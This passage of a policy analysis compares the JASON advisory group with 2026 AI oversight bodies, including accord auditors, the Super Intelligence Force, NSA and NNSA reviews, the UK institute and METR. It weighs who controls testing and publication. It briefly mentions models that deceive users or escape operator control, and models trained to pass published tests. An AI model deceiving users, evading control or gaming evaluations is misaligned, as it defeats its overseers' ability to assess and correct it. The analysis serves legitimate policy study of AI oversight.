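JASON could review the tests under a task order from the NNSA, as it did in 2006 with the laboratories' estimates of plutonium pit lifetimes. No such review is known.

### The accord's auditors and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promised to monitor its models and to set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then checks the monitoring again (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). A committee of independent board members receives reports from both the internal team and the external evaluator.

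The accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify one method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company will therefore presumably choose and pay its own auditor, and could replace one whose findings it disliked. That would give companies more control over who reviews them than DARPA sought over JASON, where it demanded only three places.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called the approach "self-policing", and by November his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. The signatories agreed that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law as the technology develops.

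The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, coordinates federal policy and does not test models. It must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. It will also review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and failures, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

Its four leaders are all serving officials who report to Trump and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The other three are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, who runs the Pentagon's Research and Engineering office.

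The office Michael now heads let JASON's contract lapse in 2019 under an earlier chief, and the Senate's defense bill would make the office responsible for JASON again. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, two of the four came from technology businesses. Michael was an executive at Uber, and Scott Kupor, the personnel chief, was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

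Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. The list does not include university scientists. Trump has separately asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, the modern version of the committee that Nixon closed, for a report on AI risks.

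### Who controls each body

| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | Who sees the results | Who may publish | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce center | Commerce Department, with White House intervention | Congress, through the department | The center and officials it reports to, and usually the company | The center, if officials allow it | Probably the commerce secretary |
| NSA-led review | President, who chooses the agency heads | Existing agency budgets | Cleared officials, and developers "as appropriate" | The agencies, but the test is classified | President; a company can also decline to take part |
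| NNSA and laboratory tests | NNSA and the laboratories | Mainly the Department of Energy | NNSA, and the company as far as secrecy rules allow | NNSA, and the company for its own work | Either side |
| Accord auditors | Each company | Presumably each company | Company managers and a board committee | Presumably the company | Each company |
| Super Intelligence Force | President | Not disclosed | President and chief of staff | White House | President |

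None of the five has JASON's two main strengths, control over its own membership and income from several agencies. The Commerce center comes closest to controlling its membership because it recruits its own researchers, but political officials can remove the director they work under.

The government or a company also sets most of the questions. The June order concerns hacking, so it does not require the NSA's director to ask whether a model deceives its users or escapes its operators' control. The accord covers both unauthorized access to computer systems and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but the companies will meet to write the standards themselves.

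The only advantage the NSA and the NNSA have over JASON is their access to government secrets, which they own and can see without a task order.

### Where the comparison with JASON fails

Few AI experts have the protection that a university salary gave the Jasons. Nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), and private owners control almost 80 percent of the world's AI computing power. Researchers who stay at universities often depend on companies for the computers they need.

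A rule like JASON's former tenure requirement would exclude many of the people who best understand the most advanced models. JASON's 2017 report on AI did not foresee general-purpose models, which suggests that leaving these people out is risky.

JASON's 1995 panel on nuclear testing is a partial precedent, because it included people who had designed weapons at the laboratories, and a government body could likewise recruit former AI company staff. But many of them hold extremely valuable shares, so they have more to lose from a critical report than a retired weapons designer with a pension. A panel would have to require members to sell their shares or stay out of studies of their old employers. Burns's removal discourages even this approach, because the White House treated his past employer as a reason to exclude him.

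The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. Its candidates include centers run by MITRE, JASON's current administrator, and by IDA, JASON's first. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not rely on money from AI developers, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. The NSA and other cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

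Using the centers would remove dependence on the companies but not on the Pentagon, which finances the centers. MITRE's administrative work for JASON does not show how well it would perform as an assessor. Still, the centers could start soon, while finding enough tenured professors with recent experience of the largest models could take years.

The government owns its warhead designs, so once it had cleared the Jasons and approved a study, it could show them whatever it chose. An AI company, however, owns its model's weights, training data and training methods, and a government clearance does not entitle anyone to see them. The June order relies on developers' consent and promises to protect their intellectual property and confidential information.

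An independent tester of AI models needs permission from both the government and the company. The government may refuse to reveal which attacks it can detect, and the company may refuse to reveal how its model works. The company also owns the evidence and could lose customers over a bad report, a problem JASON did not have. Sensitive details of many companies' models would also accumulate on government computers, which the Congressional Research Service warns could attract attackers.

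The most practical obstacle is JASON's summer timetable. If a developer brought a new model to the government in November, JASON would answer about 11 months later, whereas the June order allows reviewers at most 30 days. A review of plutonium can stay useful for years, but an AI company may replace a model before the Jasons finish a summer study.

Tests also become less useful over time. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, so governments need questions that the models have never seen. Agencies will keep needing new questions, so permanent staff should write them.

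JASON never tested warheads itself, however, so the bodies that test AI, such as the Commerce center and the NSA, are more like the weapons laboratories. The government does not yet seem to have a separate group, like JASON, to review those tests. Such a group could work at JASON's pace, because questions such as how much a 30-day test can prove change more slowly than the models do. Its members would still need clearances, and the companies would still control their own secrets.

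### The case for security agencies

The best argument for having AI safety experts inside national-security agencies is the agencies' knowledge of threats. If an AI model finds a flaw in a power station's software, officials who know which flaws foreign governments already use can judge whether the discovery is new and how urgently the operator must repair it, which a university laboratory usually cannot do. The same applies to nuclear weapons, for which the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has no civilian substitute.

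Some secrecy is also necessary. Hickok (2026) criticizes the June order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but she accepts that a classified test stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Publishing the test questions would also let developers train their models to pass.

Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, argues that the private sector knows much more about AI safety than the government, so the review's main purpose is to give officials a head start on what is coming. It adds that the government would want to keep what it learns about attack and defense private anyway.

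Security agencies also have classified computers and staff who are used to protecting valuable secrets. A developer has good reason to worry about lending an unreleased model to an office without them.

Authority is harder to assess. Hatheway wrote in May that a review without consequences would not be meaningful oversight, and the Commerce center depends on voluntary agreements. The export control order against Anthropic showed that the government can stop a company from offering a model. But the government used a trade rule, and the voluntary framework was not yet finished. A published procedure with a right of appeal could give a civilian agency the same power.

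Some people told ABC News that moving the Commerce center closer to the White House could also raise its standing and budget.

### The case against

The NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so a model that is good at hacking is both a danger it must assess and a tool it may want. Semafor's reference to offensive capabilities shows this dual interest, though Semafor presents it as an argument for the agency's involvement. The agency may be reluctant to recommend that a company weaken such a model, or to tell the public how the model works.

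Security agencies may also narrow the subject. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes whether a model follows human values, to protecting AI and other systems from attack. The shift began before the NSA took on its new role, but that role makes it harder to reverse because the agency's expertise and its test both concern cyber operations.

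The Super Intelligence Force has another conflict because Trump told it to ensure that the United States leads the world in AI. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said. An official who believes that will find it hard to recommend a long delay for an American model.

Hickok notes that the June order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give the Government Accountability Office a role. She adds that nobody could obtain the criteria or the results through a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request. FOIA still applies to the agencies, but it exempts properly classified records, and courts rarely overrule a classification. Secrecy therefore protects any mistakes in the NSA's threshold, because outsiders cannot dispute it as they disputed JASON's public summaries.

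De Mooy offers a reasonable compromise based on export controls. For decades the government has published simple limits, such as encryption key length in bits, so that companies could tell whether the rules applied to them, while keeping its assessment methods classified. For AI, the government could similarly publish the abilities or the amount of computing that would trigger a review, and keep the test questions secret.

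The analogy is imperfect because a model's hacking ability is harder to measure than the length of a key, and the result depends on who tests the model and with what tools. A limit on computing would be easy to measure but might miss a small, capable model. Even so, companies and Congress would know more than they do now if there were a rough public threshold. Semafor defends the White House partly by saying that there is not yet much to hide, but if so, publishing the framework would do little harm.

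Sudden cancellation is also a risk. Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and a later president could revoke the June order just as quickly. This risk is not limited to security agencies. In 2026 the civilian Commerce center lost two directors within four months and stopped reporting on individual models, whereas JASON survived for decades with the Pentagon as its main sponsor. Placing a testing body in a civilian agency would make publication easier, but would not by itself keep the body open or free from political control.

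### Britain's institute and METR

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025, is a better-funded civilian body. It is part of the science ministry but works with the defense and intelligence agencies, so it can draw on their knowledge of threats while keeping its own staff and publishing under its own name. In November 2024, the institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of an Anthropic model they had tested before its release.

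The Commerce center's budget is about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News, which implies that the institute receives roughly $80 million a year. That pays for a permanent staff who can keep up with new models, which JASON's summer sessions could not do. But British ministers could still close or redirect the institute, and its access to unreleased models depends largely on the companies' goodwill. The comparison therefore favors the civilian model on funding and publication, but not on protection from the government in power.

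METR, a non-profit research group in California, is further from government. It measures how well AI models can carry out long tasks without help, chooses its staff and most of its research questions, and relies on donations. It has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access to their models and computing. No agency can cancel its contract, and it does not need official permission to publish.

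METR's weakness is its limited access to information. It cannot perform a classified test of nuclear or cyber knowledge on its own, and a company can refuse to let it see an unreleased model. When METR published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text. METR said this had not happened with its other reports. OpenAI therefore had power over that report similar to a sponsor's power over JASON's reports, although it did not pay for the work.

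The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that AI safety claims rely entirely on the companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. Government bodies in both countries have tested models, and METR can study any model on public sale without permission. But before release, even METR can examine only the models that a company agrees to show it.
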